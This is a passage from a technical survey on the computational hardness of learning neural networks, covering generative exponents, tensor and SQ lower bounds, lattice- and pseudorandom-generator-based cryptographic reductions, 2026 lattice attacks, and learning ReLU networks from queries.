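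For s = 2, only about d examples are needed, up to logarithmic factors. Once m is well away from zero, about d more examples are enough for any s, so for s ≥ 2 the initial search uses almost all the data. In a simulation with d = 3,000 and g(t) = t³ − 3t, Ben Arous and colleagues trained from random starts on 90 million examples, and the search used most of them. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged quickly.

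The lower bound for s ≥ 3 assumes a step size small enough to limit the random errors. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a bound of the same order for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks.

### A better starting point

For s = 3, the learner can do better by setting two indices of the moment tensor equal and summing over them. This is called a partial trace, and it leaves the vector

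E[y·(|x|² − d − 2)·x] = c₃w.

The learner averages the inputs, weighting each by its label and by how far its squared length is from the typical value, so it doesn't need to store the 10¹² entries of the full tensor.

Ignoring constants, this average has a correlation of about √M/d with w. With d = 10,000 and M = 4 million, that is 0.2. A step of power iteration on fresh data turns a correlation m into a signal-to-noise ratio of about m²√(M/d), or 20m². Starting from 0.2, the first step gives a ratio of 0.8 and a correlation of about 0.62, and the second gives a correlation of about 0.99. Starting from a random guess with a correlation of 0.01, one step gives a ratio of only 0.002, so the guess gets no closer to w. Improving on a random start takes about d² = 10⁸ examples.

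*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that this approach works with about d^(s/2) examples for s ≥ 2. For even s, the partial trace leaves a matrix, and the learner starts from its leading eigenvector. The running time is about d^(s/2+1), roughly the time needed to read the data once. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) reports that rescaling all inputs to the same length, a common preprocessing step, leaves the number of examples unchanged but raises the best running time to about d^s.

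Stochastic gradient descent can also reach d^(s/2) if the learner first smooths the loss by averaging it over nearby weights, according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). For tensor PCA, local search from a random start can succeed down to the same threshold as unfolding, although researchers long believed it was inferior. Das and Schramm (2026) show this in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, using Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps. They change the noise level gradually and average the positions visited instead of taking the last one. The slow rate d^(s−1) is therefore a limit of the plain algorithm, not of local search in general.

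Any correlational (CSQ) learner needs at least about d^(s/2) examples. Two targets with random directions have a correlation of about d^(−s/2). By the counting argument for nearly uncorrelated targets, the learner therefore needs queries with a tolerance of about d^(−s/4), which take about d^(s/2) examples to simulate.

### Transforming the labels

A learner that isn't limited to correlational queries can sometimes do much better. Take g(t) = t³ − 3t with clean labels. The average of y·x is zero, so it doesn't reveal the hidden direction. But t³ − 3t exceeds 2 only when t exceeds 2, so the learner can estimate the direction by averaging the inputs whose labels are above 2.

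About 2.3 percent of examples pass this test, and for them w·x averages 2.37. When d = 10,000, about 1,000 of 44,000 examples remain. The average of their inputs is 2.37w plus noise of length about 3.2, so it has a correlation of 0.6 with w. With 440,000 examples, the correlation rises to 0.92. The number of examples needed now grows in proportion to d instead of d^(3/2).

Replacing y with T(y), which is 1 for labels above 2 and 0 otherwise, lowered the information exponent from 3 to 1. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent s* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. Equivalently, s* is the smallest m ≥ 1 for which the average of He_m(w·x) over examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels.

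| g(t) | Information exponent s | Generative exponent s* | Efficient learning for d = 10,000, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 10⁴ |
| \|t\| | 2 | 2 | 10⁴ |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | 1 | 10⁴ |
| t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10⁴ |
| t²e^(−t²) | 4 | 4 | 10⁸ |

Every non-constant polynomial has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and it is 2 only if the polynomial is even. Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka had already shown in 2020 that about d examples are enough for polynomials.

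No transformation of the label lowers the exponent of the target in the last row. For example, a label of about 0.303 occurs when t² is 0.5 or 1.756. Given that label, the two values have probabilities of about 0.602 and 0.398, so t² averages 1, exactly as it does without the label. The same is true for every other label, because the probabilities are always inversely proportional to the distance of t² from 1. The average of He₂(t) = t² − 1 is therefore zero for every label, and the odd-order averages are zero by symmetry. The average first depends on the label at order 4. Damian and colleagues prove that smooth functions exist with any generative exponent, and that adding Gaussian noise to the labels doesn't change the exponent.

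They prove that an SQ learner with polynomially many queries, each as accurate as an average over M examples, needs M of at least about d^(s*/2). Low-degree polynomials also fail with fewer examples than this. Their algorithm matches the bound for s* ≥ 2. It replaces each label with the average of He_s*(w·x) given that label, then runs the partial-trace method. A version of it also works when g is unknown.

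Ordinary training can transform labels without being designed to. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) cites a result that this happens when each example is used twice. The first step on an example adds a term proportional to its label y to the weights. The second step passes that term through the activation, so the update depends nonlinearly on y.

### How solid the gap is

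For s* > 2, the evidence therefore suggests that efficient learners need about d^(s*/2) examples, while about d are enough with unlimited computation. Part of this evidence rests on low-degree polynomials. Mao's counterexample to the low-degree conjecture extends to symmetric tensors and to Gaussian data, so neither symmetry nor Gaussian data alone rules out such counterexamples. However, a single noisy power of w lacks the algebraic structure of Mao's counterexample.

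Evidence that tensor PCA is hard also comes from reductions, which apply to all polynomial-time algorithms. *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (2026), the companion to Das and Schramm's paper, cites a proof by Brennan and Bresler that the problem is hard below the threshold if a hypergraph version of the planted clique problem is hard. *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (2026) connects tensor PCA to solving noisy random equations modulo 2 with k variables each. These reductions concern tensors with independent noise, so they don't transfer automatically to moments estimated from labeled examples.

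Heavy label noise can create a gap even when s* = 2. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) considers even functions g whose signal has variance λ relative to the noise. As λ shrinks, about d/λ examples suffice with unlimited computation, while the best algorithm of a broad iterative type needs about d/λ^b. Here b is the smallest power for which E[g(t)^b·(t² − 1)] is not zero. For t⁴ − 6t² + 3, b is 2 because the learner has to square the labels, which amplifies the noise. If λ = 0.01, the two requirements are on the order of 100d and 10,000d examples.

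The same exponent matters in wide networks without label noise, because the neurons the learner hasn't found act as noise. Defilippis and colleagues consider k neurons with random weights, equal output coefficients and an even activation. They find that telling the neurons apart takes about kd examples with unlimited computation and k^b·d with the algorithms they study. The ReLU has b = 1 because c₂ is not zero, so they find no such gap for it.

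### Several directions

With several hidden directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz give the example

y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃,

where each zᵢ is the sign of wᵢ·x and the wᵢ are perpendicular. Finding all three directions at once from the product would take about d^(3/2) examples. But the first term reveals w₁ from about d examples. The learner can then compute z₁y = 1 + z₂z₃, which reveals the other two at order 2, again from about d examples.

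In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) define an exponent for this process as the order of the hardest step when the learner makes the best use of what it has already found. For a fixed number of directions and an exponent ℓ, they prove that an efficient algorithm can succeed with about d^(ℓ/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and that low-degree polynomials need about that many. The algorithm unfolds the estimated tensor into a matrix and multiplies it by its own transpose, leaving out the products of an example with itself. If it included those products, it would need about d^((2ℓ−1)/3) examples.

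For every fixed ReLU network, of any depth and with or without biases, ℓ is at most 2. An efficient learner can therefore find the span of the first-layer weights from a number of examples proportional to d. This does not contradict the CSQ lower bound of d^Ω(k) for networks hidden in a plane, because transforming the labels reveals the plane. Almost every linear change of the hidden coordinates reduces ℓ to at most 2, so larger exponents usually require a carefully tuned function.

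When there are several hidden directions, the algorithm that needs the fewest examples may not be the fastest. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz mix two parity functions (products of signs), one over 4 directions and the other over 8, with 2 directions in common. The smaller parity generates the label with probability d^(−3/2). Starting with the larger parity takes about d⁴ examples and d⁸ steps, while starting with the smaller one takes about d⁵ examples and d⁷ steps. Their lower bounds suggest that no algorithm can achieve both d⁴ examples and d⁷ steps.

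### Fixed and growing exponents

None of these gaps makes learning intractable while the exponent stays fixed. For t²e^(−t²), an efficient learner needs about d² examples and d³ steps, which is a lot for large d but still polynomial. The lower bounds imply only that a learner with too few examples cannot succeed quickly, though extra computation can replace some of the data. In Damian and colleagues' low-degree calculation, polynomials of degree D, which take about d^D steps to compute, need roughly d²/D examples when s* = 4. For d = 10,000, reducing the number of examples by a factor of 100 would therefore take about 10⁴⁰⁰ steps.

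A parity over r perpendicular directions has ℓ = r, because the learner gets no information about the label from fewer than all r signs. For d = 10,000, the requirement d^(r/2) is 10⁸ examples for r = 4 and 10²⁰ for r = 10. This requirement becomes superpolynomial when r grows with d, as the CSQ bound d^Ω(k) does when k grows with d.

ReLU networks can become hard to learn in the same way, even though ℓ is at most 2 for each fixed network, because the bound hides a factor that depends on the network. Suppose a ReLU network approximates t²e^(−t²) so closely that λ₂², the squared strength of its second-order signal, is small. Using that signal takes about d/λ₂² examples. If λ₂² is below 1/d, this is more than d², and the network is as hard to learn at that d as a target with exponent 4. Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that the factor can also grow exponentially with the number of directions,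 as for the sum of r − 1 squares and a parity over r directions. A proof that learning ReLU networks takes superpolynomial time must therefore use networks that become more complicated as d grows, such as the rapidly oscillating ones in cryptographic reductions.

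## Hardness derived from cryptography

Without the key, nobody can distinguish the output of a secure encryption scheme from random data in a reasonable time. A learner that predicts labels better than chance shows that the labels aren't random. So if we can turn the scheme's output into examples labeled by a small network, a fast learner for such networks would break the scheme. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner works or what kind of function it outputs, so it covers both proper and improper learners, including those that use single examples instead of averages. It does require assuming that the scheme is secure.

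Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced this method in the late 1980s. Public-key encryption is the clearest example. Anyone can encrypt, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. An attacker can therefore create as many labeled examples as it likes by encrypting random bits, with each ciphertext as the input and its bit as the label. Learning from these examples means learning to decrypt without the key. So if the encryption is secure and some small network can decrypt, networks of that kind are hard to learn.

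### Networks that decrypt

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied this idea to two encryption schemes by Oded Regev. One of the schemes uses learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret whole numbers from linear equations modulo q when the answers contain small errors. Suppose that q = 17 and the secret is s = (3, 5). An attacker might see these equations:

- 2s₁ + 7s₂ = 8 (the exact answer is 7)
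- 4s₁ + s₂ = 16 (the exact answer is 0, and 16 is the same as −1)
- 11s₁ + 3s₂ = 14 (exact).

Gaussian elimination on the first two equations gives s = (4, 0), which is the wrong secret and misses the third answer by 4. An attacker can try all 289 possible secrets when there are two unknowns, but with hundreds of unknowns there are too many to try, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

To encrypt with LWE, the owner of the secret publishes a list of such equations. A sender encrypts the bit 0 by adding up a random selection of them. The first and third add up to 13s₁ + 10s₂ = 5. To encrypt the bit 1, the sender also adds 8, about half of q, to the answer, which gives 13. For a ciphertext with coefficients a₁ and a₂ and answer b, the owner computes

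S = b − 3a₁ − 5a₂.

S is −84 for the first ciphertext, close to −85, a multiple of 17. For the second it is −76, about halfway between two multiples. So the bit is 0 if S is near a multiple of 17 and 1 if it is near a halfway point.

A small network can make this test. Since a₁, a₂ and b lie between 0 and 16, S lies between −128 and 16, a range that overlaps nine bands around halfway points. S is in the band from l to r exactly when (S − l)(S − r) is negative. That expression is a weighted sum of a₁, a₂, b, their squares and their pairwise products, plus a constant. If the network receives the squares and products as extra inputs, nine threshold neurons can each check one band, outputting 1 if S is in it. The bit is 0 if none of them outputs 1.

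Klivans and Sherstov prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of d^δ halfspaces, for any constant δ > 0, would solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider hard. An intersection of halfspaces is a network that outputs 1 if all of its hidden threshold neurons accept the input. The inputs in their proof are the individual bits of ciphertexts, so they are binary and the result depends on their distribution. A hardness proof for Gaussian inputs has to hide the secret in the labels alone.

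### A wave along one direction

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues introduced a version of LWE with Gaussian inputs, called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The secret is a unit vector w, and for each Gaussian input x the attacker sees

z = γ(w·x) + noise, modulo 1.

z keeps only the fractional part of γ(w·x). If γ = 20 and w·x = 0.537, then γ(w·x) = 10.74 and z is about 0.74. The values w·x = 0.487 and w·x = 0.587 give the same z. The attacker only has to decide whether the values of z come from this formula or are uniformly random and unrelated to x.

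The evidence that this is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and it can be hard to tell from the basis how short the shortest nonzero combination is. For example, the vectors (7, 4) and (9, 5) generate a lattice that contains (1, 0), because 4·(9, 5) − 5·(7, 4) = (1, 0). In the problem GapSVP, we get a basis and a length t, and must decide whether the shortest nonzero vector is shorter than t or at least α·t long. Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√d and the noise is polynomially small, a polynomial-time algorithm for CLWE would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with α polynomial in the dimension. That algorithm would work on every lattice, so CLWE is hard if GapSVP is hard for quantum algorithms on even some lattices. The tensor conjecture of Mondelli and Montanari has no such support,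 since it directly assumes that random instances are hard.

Nobody has shown that GapSVP with polynomial α is NP-hard. The main reason to believe it is hard is that the known polynomial-time algorithms solve GapSVP only when α grows exponentially with the dimension.

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, turn CLWE into a learning problem by taking the cosine of 2πz. The cosine has period 2π, so the lost whole number makes no difference, and the result is

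cos(2πγ(w·x) + 2π·noise).

This is the output of a single cosine neuron with a small error. If z was random, the labels are unrelated to x, and no function predicts them better than a constant. The attacker runs the learner, and if the learned function beats the constant on fresh examples, the data came from CLWE. So no polynomial-time learner can do even slightly better than the constant prediction, provided that GapSVP is hard for quantum computers.

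For any fixed γ, low-order moments determine w, because the second Hermite coefficient of cos(2πγt), −(2πγ)²·e^(−2π²γ²), is nonzero for all positive γ. But γ has to grow with d, and at d = 100 and γ = 20 the coefficient has magnitude about 10^(−3425), far too small to estimate.

Song and colleagues give an exponential-time learner that needs only about d·log(γ/β) examples, so the hardness doesn't come from a lack of data. Here β bounds the error in each label and is below a small constant.

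Their hardness theorem has two weaknesses as a statement about ordinary networks. First, the target is a cosine, which a ReLU network with width polynomial in γ can approximate only with some extra error. Second, the label errors aren't independent noise. An error in z shifts the label a lot where the cosine is steep and hardly at all near a peak. The theorem therefore allows any small errors, even ones an adversary chooses. A sceptic could say that these errors, rather than the network, make the problem hard.

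### Solving the problem when labels are nearly exact

The cosine neuron is hard to learn only if there is some noise. Song and colleagues prove this using the LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982), which finds fairly short vectors in a lattice in polynomial time.

A clean label y tells the learner that γ(w·x) equals K + u or K − u, where u = arccos(y)/2π and K is an unknown whole number. If the learner knew K and the sign for d examples, it would have d linear equations for the d unknown numbers in γw. To find them, it takes d + 1 examples. Their inputs must be linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σλᵢxᵢ = 0. It follows that

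Σ λᵢ(Kᵢ ± uᵢ) = 0,

and the only unknowns are whole numbers and signs.

Here is a case with d = 1. Suppose γw = 3.7 and the inputs are 1 and 0.83. The products are 3.7 = 4 − 0.3 and 3.071 = 3 + 0.071, but the labels reveal only 0.3 and 0.071. Since the second input is 0.83 times the first, the learner looks for whole numbers with

0.83·(K₁ ± 0.3) = K₂ ± 0.071.

Taking K₁ = 4 with a minus sign and K₂ = 3 with a plus sign makes both sides equal 3.071. No other K₁ between −10 and 10 works, except in the same solution with every sign reversed, which is harmless because the cosine gives the same labels for w and −w. The learner then divides 3.7 by the first input to get w.

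In higher dimensions there are too many combinations to try, but the right one corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice the learner can construct. LLL is guaranteed to find this vector only if every unrelated vector is longer by an exponential factor, which requires extremely precise labels. Song and colleagues prove that the method works if the noise is at most e^(−d³), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For d = 100, the labels must be correct to more than 400,000 decimal places, while ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16.

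The statistical query (SQ) lower bounds for periodic targets hold even with clean labels, so this learner does something no SQ learner can. Like Gaussian elimination on parities, it uses individual labels instead of averages. It also needs the labels to be accurate to many digits, so it fails when all of them are very slightly off.

### From the wave to a ReLU network

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, remove both weaknesses of the cosine theorem. Their target is exactly a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and the noise is independent and Gaussian. I will follow their reduction with d = 10,000 (so γ = 2√d = 200), a million examples, and label noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01.

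The attacker replaces z in each CLWE example (x, z) with φ(z), where φ is a triangle wave of period 1 that moves between −¼ and ¼ with slope 1 or −1. As with the cosine, the whole number lost from z makes no difference because φ is periodic. Because the slope is never steeper than 1, noise ξ in z changes the label by at most |ξ|.

The attacker adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every label. If σ is much larger than the old error ξ, the noise practically hides it. Li and colleagues measure the remaining effect by the total variation distance, the most the old error can change the probability of any event. For one example, this distance is at most the standard deviation of ξ divided by (√(2π)·σ). If ξ has standard deviation 10^(−10) and σ = 0.01, the bound is about 4 × 10^(−9), so over a million examples the old error changes the learner's chance of success by at most 0.4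 percentage points. The labels now look like φ(γ(w·x)) plus independent Gaussian noise.

**Build the wave from ReLUs.** A network can't produce infinitely many oscillations, but it can reproduce the wave exactly between −R and R and give zero elsewhere. For R = 1, the formula is

σ(t+1) − 2σ(t+¾) + 2σ(t+¼) − 2σ(t−¼) + 2σ(t−¾) − σ(t−1),

where σ(·) again means the ReLU. Each term changes the slope at one corner of the zigzag. In general this takes 4R + 2 neurons. With R = 2,000, the network has 8,002 neurons, and it differs from the full wave only when |w·x| exceeds 10. The probability of that is about 10^(−23), so a million examples will almost certainly not include such an input.

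The attacker runs the learner on the data and tests it on fresh examples. If the data came from CLWE, it looks like data from a noisy ReLU network, so the learner predicts the labels better than a constant does. If z was random, the labels are independent of x, and the learner can't beat a constant. The attacker tells the two cases apart by comparing the learner's error on the fresh examples with its error on random labels that the attacker made up.

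The theorem covers every width k that grows faster than √(d log d), and noise as small as any inverse polynomial in d. The constant prediction has a squared error of 1/48. If GapSVP is hard, no polynomial-time learner can improve on this by even an inverse polynomial amount. The network can be narrower than its input, as in this example. This doesn't contradict the tensor methods that handle up to d neurons, because those methods require linearly independent weight vectors, and the ones here are all parallel.

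Li and colleagues also extend the result to much smaller noise. If σ = 2^(−d^η) with η below ½, a fast learner would solve GapSVP in dimension n ≈ d^(1−η) with approximation factor α = 2^O(n^(η/(1−η))). For η = ⅓ this factor is 2^O(√n), much better than LLL's 2^O(n). The result leaves open the case where labels are exact or have exponentially small noise. A method like LLL might work there, but its practical value would be doubtful because real labels are never that exact.

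The construction needs biases and coefficients of both signs. A sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients is a convex function, with or without biases, and a wave isn't convex. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the network can't oscillate as the input moves away from the origin. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks with mixed signs and no biases, and neither does the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

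### Clean labels and a second hidden layer

For networks with more layers, cryptographic hardness holds even without noise. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved this in 2021, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one. It is local if each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

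Suppose the seed is 101101 and a rule computes each output bit from five seed bits by adding the first three and the product of the last two, modulo 2. For the group of positions (1, 3, 4, 2, 6), the bits are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the output is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0·1 = 1 modulo 2. For the group (2, 5, 6, 3, 4), the output is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1·1 = 0 modulo 2. The groups are public, but the seed is secret. Without the product, each output would be a linear equation in the seed bits, and Gaussian elimination would recover the seed.

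Each output bit can serve as the label of an example whose input describes the bit's group. The seed determines the target function, which a small network can compute because the rule involves only a few bits. A learner that predicted the output for new groups could be used to distinguish the generator's output from random bits. With a seed of 1,000 bits and an output of a million bits, the learner would see a million examples, a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 × 10¹² possible groups of five positions.

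Daniely and Vardi then replace the binary inputs with Gaussian ones, using their signs as the bits, as in the parity construction described earlier. This requires a deeper network. In later papers, Song and colleagues describe the result as a bound for two hidden layers, while Li and colleagues describe it as a bound for three.

Chen and colleagues refined this conversion in 2022, in the paper where they also proved the SQ bound for two hidden layers. Their cryptographic bound uses learning with rounding, a variant of LWE that replaces random errors with rounding. With the secret (3, 5) and modulus 17, the attacker might learn only whether each exact answer is between 0 and 8 ("low") or between 9 and 16 ("high"). The three equations above have exact answers 7, 0 and 14, so the attacker would see "low", "low" and "high". Rounding conceals the answer's last digits just as random errors do,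 but the same input always gets the same label. A network can therefore compute the labels exactly, so the hardness holds even without noise.

| Result | Assumption | Network | Signs and biases | Inputs | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | Hard problems on general lattices | One hidden layer of d^δ threshold neurons | Biases | Binary, chosen to suit the proof | None |
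| Song and colleagues | GapSVP on general lattices | One cosine neuron | Not applicable | Gaussian | Polynomially small, adversarial |
| Daniely and Vardi (2021) | Local pseudorandom generators | Two or three hidden layers, depending on the count | Both signs, biases | Gaussian | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Learning with rounding | Two hidden layers | Both signs, biases | Gaussian | None |
| Li and colleagues | GapSVP on general lattices | One hidden layer, k above √(d log d) | Both signs, biases | Gaussian | Polynomially small, Gaussian |

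### Do natural weights or data help?

All of these networks have carefully chosen weights, and trained networks probably don't look like them. In a 2020 paper on "natural weights", Daniely and Vardi proved that if the inputs remain arbitrary, most one-hidden-layer networks with random weights, such as normal or uniform ones, are also hard to learn, assuming that certain random constraint satisfaction problems are hard.

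The underlying difficulty is that the inputs can compensate for the weights. If W is the weight matrix of a hard network and M is any invertible matrix, then

Wx = (WM)(M⁻¹x).

A network with weights WM computes the same labels on the inputs M⁻¹x as a network with weights W computes on x. If the rows of W are perpendicular and of length 1, and M has independent Gaussian entries, then WM also has independent Gaussian entries. Randomness in the weights therefore does little to make learning easier when an adversary can choose inputs that undo it.

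In their 2023 paper on smoothness and degeneracy, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi studied whether networks remain hard to learn when both the weights and the inputs are better behaved. They used smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks the problem and a little random noise is then added to it. The noise destroys any delicate coincidences among the weights that hardness might depend on. Assuming local pseudorandom generators exist, they proved that networks with two hidden layers remain hard to learn under Gaussian inputs even after noise is added to all the weights and biases. Under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn when noise perturbs both the parameters and an otherwise arbitrary input distribution. The hard networks leave enough room between the cases they must tell apart that small changes in the weights don't alter the labels that matter.

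By contrast, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues learns one-hidden-layer networks with smoothed weights under Gaussian inputs. It fails, apparently unavoidably, if we add a hidden layer or if the inputs are only smoothed rather than Gaussian. So Gaussian inputs help the learner in ways beyond removing the fine details an adversary could choose.

Real data may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the data appear to have, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis. Photographs, for example, have millions of pixels but may vary in far fewer ways. Bobak Kiani, Jason Wang and Melanie Weber found in 2024 that low dimension and bounded curvature don't make learning easy. Even a smooth curve, which is one-dimensional, can wind through space and pass close to every corner of a high-dimensional cube, so a hard problem on binary inputs becomes a hard problem on the curve.

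Such a curve has to be very long, because a cube in 100 dimensions has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ corners. Kiani and colleagues show that learning becomes feasible if the surface also has a small enough volume, because then a moderate number of examples covers it and the learner can copy the label of a nearby example. It's hard to say whether the surfaces that real data lie on have a small enough volume for this to help. My guess is that most natural data sets fall between the two cases.

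### The lattice attacks of November 2026

Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems on November 30, 2026. The attack may bear on the assumptions behind the results above, since three of them rely directly on the hardness of lattice problems and learning with rounding is closely related to those problems.

The attack concerns structured lattices, in which a large matrix consists of blocks. Each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, and the number that wraps round changes sign. A block with 256 rows needs 256 numbers instead of 65,536, which makes encryption faster. The size of a block is the ring degree n, and the number of blocks across is roughly the rank r. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, the attack takes about n^(poly(r)·log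 n) steps. For fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which grows only a little faster than polynomial. If we ignore constants and the rank, n = 1,024 gives 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for an algorithm that takes 2^n steps.

The constants and the rank matter in practice. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations on even the smallest parameters of the current encryption standards, many more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use fixed ring degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack gains its advantage only at extremely large degrees. The theoretical question, though, depends on the attack's asymptotic complexity. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that we can no longer consider the structured versions of LWE hard for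 quantum computers.

None of the learning bounds uses these structured versions. Li et al. and Song et al. rely on GapSVP for arbitrary lattices, and Klivans and Sherstov rely on Regev's schemes, which also use general lattices. Chen et al. use plain learning with rounding. Structured lattices are a special case, so an attack on them doesn't give an algorithm for all lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security.

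CIRG adds that other findings in the set strengthen the theoretical foundation of cryptography on unstructured lattices. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the set consists of four papers formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But CIRG's statement doesn't describe the supporting theorems, so we can't tell from it whether they bear on GapSVP with polynomial factors, the version that the learning bounds need.

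Li and colleagues cite a classical reduction from ordinary LWE to CLWE by Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. Because of this reduction, a fast classical learner for the networks Li and colleagues study would give a fast classical algorithm for LWE. The networks therefore remain hard to learn on a classical computer as long as LWE is classically hard, even if a quantum computer could solve general lattice problems quickly.

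Classical attacks have also improved. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents an attack that builds on preprints refuting the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability problems take exponential time. ChatGPT wrote the derivation, prompted by Smart, and included extensions to unstructured LWE. For suitable noise and n unknowns, the exponent falls from order n to about n/√(log n). With n = 1,000 and constants ignored, the running time would drop from 2^1000 to about 2^316. The attack still takes far more than polynomial time, so the learning bounds still hold, but a claim that learning takes fully exponential time would no longer be safe. The weaknesses in older cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on December 5 are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the lattice-based standards.

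I trust the bounds based on general lattices more than those based on local generators. The latter assume that no fast algorithm can distinguish a local generator's output from random bits when the seed and groups are random, and no theorem derives this from the worst-case hardness of some older problem. Assumptions of this kind have failed before. The 2013 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived many hardness results from a broad conjecture about random constraint satisfaction problems, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer disproved two years later. Researchers have since recovered many of the same results from narrower assumptions, including ones about local generators.

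## What changes when the learner can choose the inputs

The hardness results so far concern a learner that cannot choose its inputs. With query access, the learner picks any input x and receives the network's output f(x). Someone trying to copy a company's model through an online interface has roughly this kind of access, and security researchers call such copying model extraction. In most of the theory, the goal is still a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs.

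Lower bounds for random examples don't carry over to learners that choose their inputs, because the proofs fail once the learner makes a query. In the reduction by Li and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know the secret direction w gives the learner random labeled inputs. If the learner queries another input, the attacker can't compute the output without w.

Queries also make those networks easy to learn. With γ = 200, the hidden wave rises or falls with slope 200 along w, so its gradient at almost any typical input is 200w or −200w. The learner can measure the gradient by querying one point and then a point a tiny distance away along each coordinate, which takes 10,001 queries for 10,000 input coordinates. For the ReLU networks hidden in a plane, every gradient lies in the plane, so the gradients at two points usually reveal it.

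### Following a line through input space

For a general one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the learner can move along a line x₀ + t·v. The quantity wᵢ·x + bᵢ changes at a constant rate along the line, so each neuron switches on or off once, at

t = −(wᵢ·x₀ + bᵢ)/(wᵢ·v).

Between switching points, the output is linear in t. At neuron i's switching point, the slope changes by aᵢ|wᵢ·v|, so the graph bends upward if aᵢ is positive and downward if it is negative. Neurons with coefficients of opposite sign can cancel in a statistical moment, but here each neuron's bend appears separately.

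Take f(t) = max(0, t−1) − 2·max(0, t−3). Six queries are enough to find its three linear pieces.

| Queries | Outputs | Linear piece |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| t = 2 and 2.1 | 1 and 1.1 | t − 1 |
| t = 5 and 5.1 | 0 and −0.1 | 5 − t |

The first two pieces meet at t = 1, where the slope rises by 1. The last two meet at t = 3, where it falls by 2. Each meeting point corresponds to one neuron, and the change in slope there is that neuron's coefficient.

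With more input variables, the same subtraction gives whole weight vectors. The network σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 2σ(x₁ − x₂ − 3) equals f along the line x₂ = 0. Near (0, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), its output is 0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and −x₁ + 4x₂ + 5, respectively. Subtracting each formula from the next gives x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and −2(x₁ − x₂ − 3), which contain all the weights and biases.

A bend doesn't show which side the neuron is active on, because σ(t) and σ(−t) differ only by the linear function t. For example, f(t) also equals max(0, 1−t) − 2·max(0, 3−t) + 5 − t. A learner that may add a linear function to its output therefore doesn't need to determine the active side.

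### When the bends lie close together

The example was easy because the queries happened to hit every piece. A natural way to find the pieces is binary search, in which the learner compares the slopes at the ends and the middle of an interval and continues in a half where they differ. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show how this fails with the network

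σ(t−a) + σ(t−a−δ) − σ(2t−2a−δ).

The network's output is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. Until a query lands on this bump, every slope the learner measures is zero, so it can't tell which half to search. Finding the bump takes about 1/δ queries.

Missing the bump often causes little error. With δ = 0.001, predicting zero gives a squared error below 10^(−10). But if we multiply the network by δ^(−3/2), which is about 31,600 here, the squared error can be about 0.03, and with this scaling it stays at that level however narrow the bump is. The number of queries therefore has to depend on the size of the weights.

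Chen, Klivans and Meka replace binary search with a search over short, equal intervals along a long stretch of a random line. They measure the network's linear formula at the middle of each interval. The difference between the formulas for any two intervals is a candidate neuron. If a bend is well away from the others, the difference between the formulas on either side of it is exactly the neuron.

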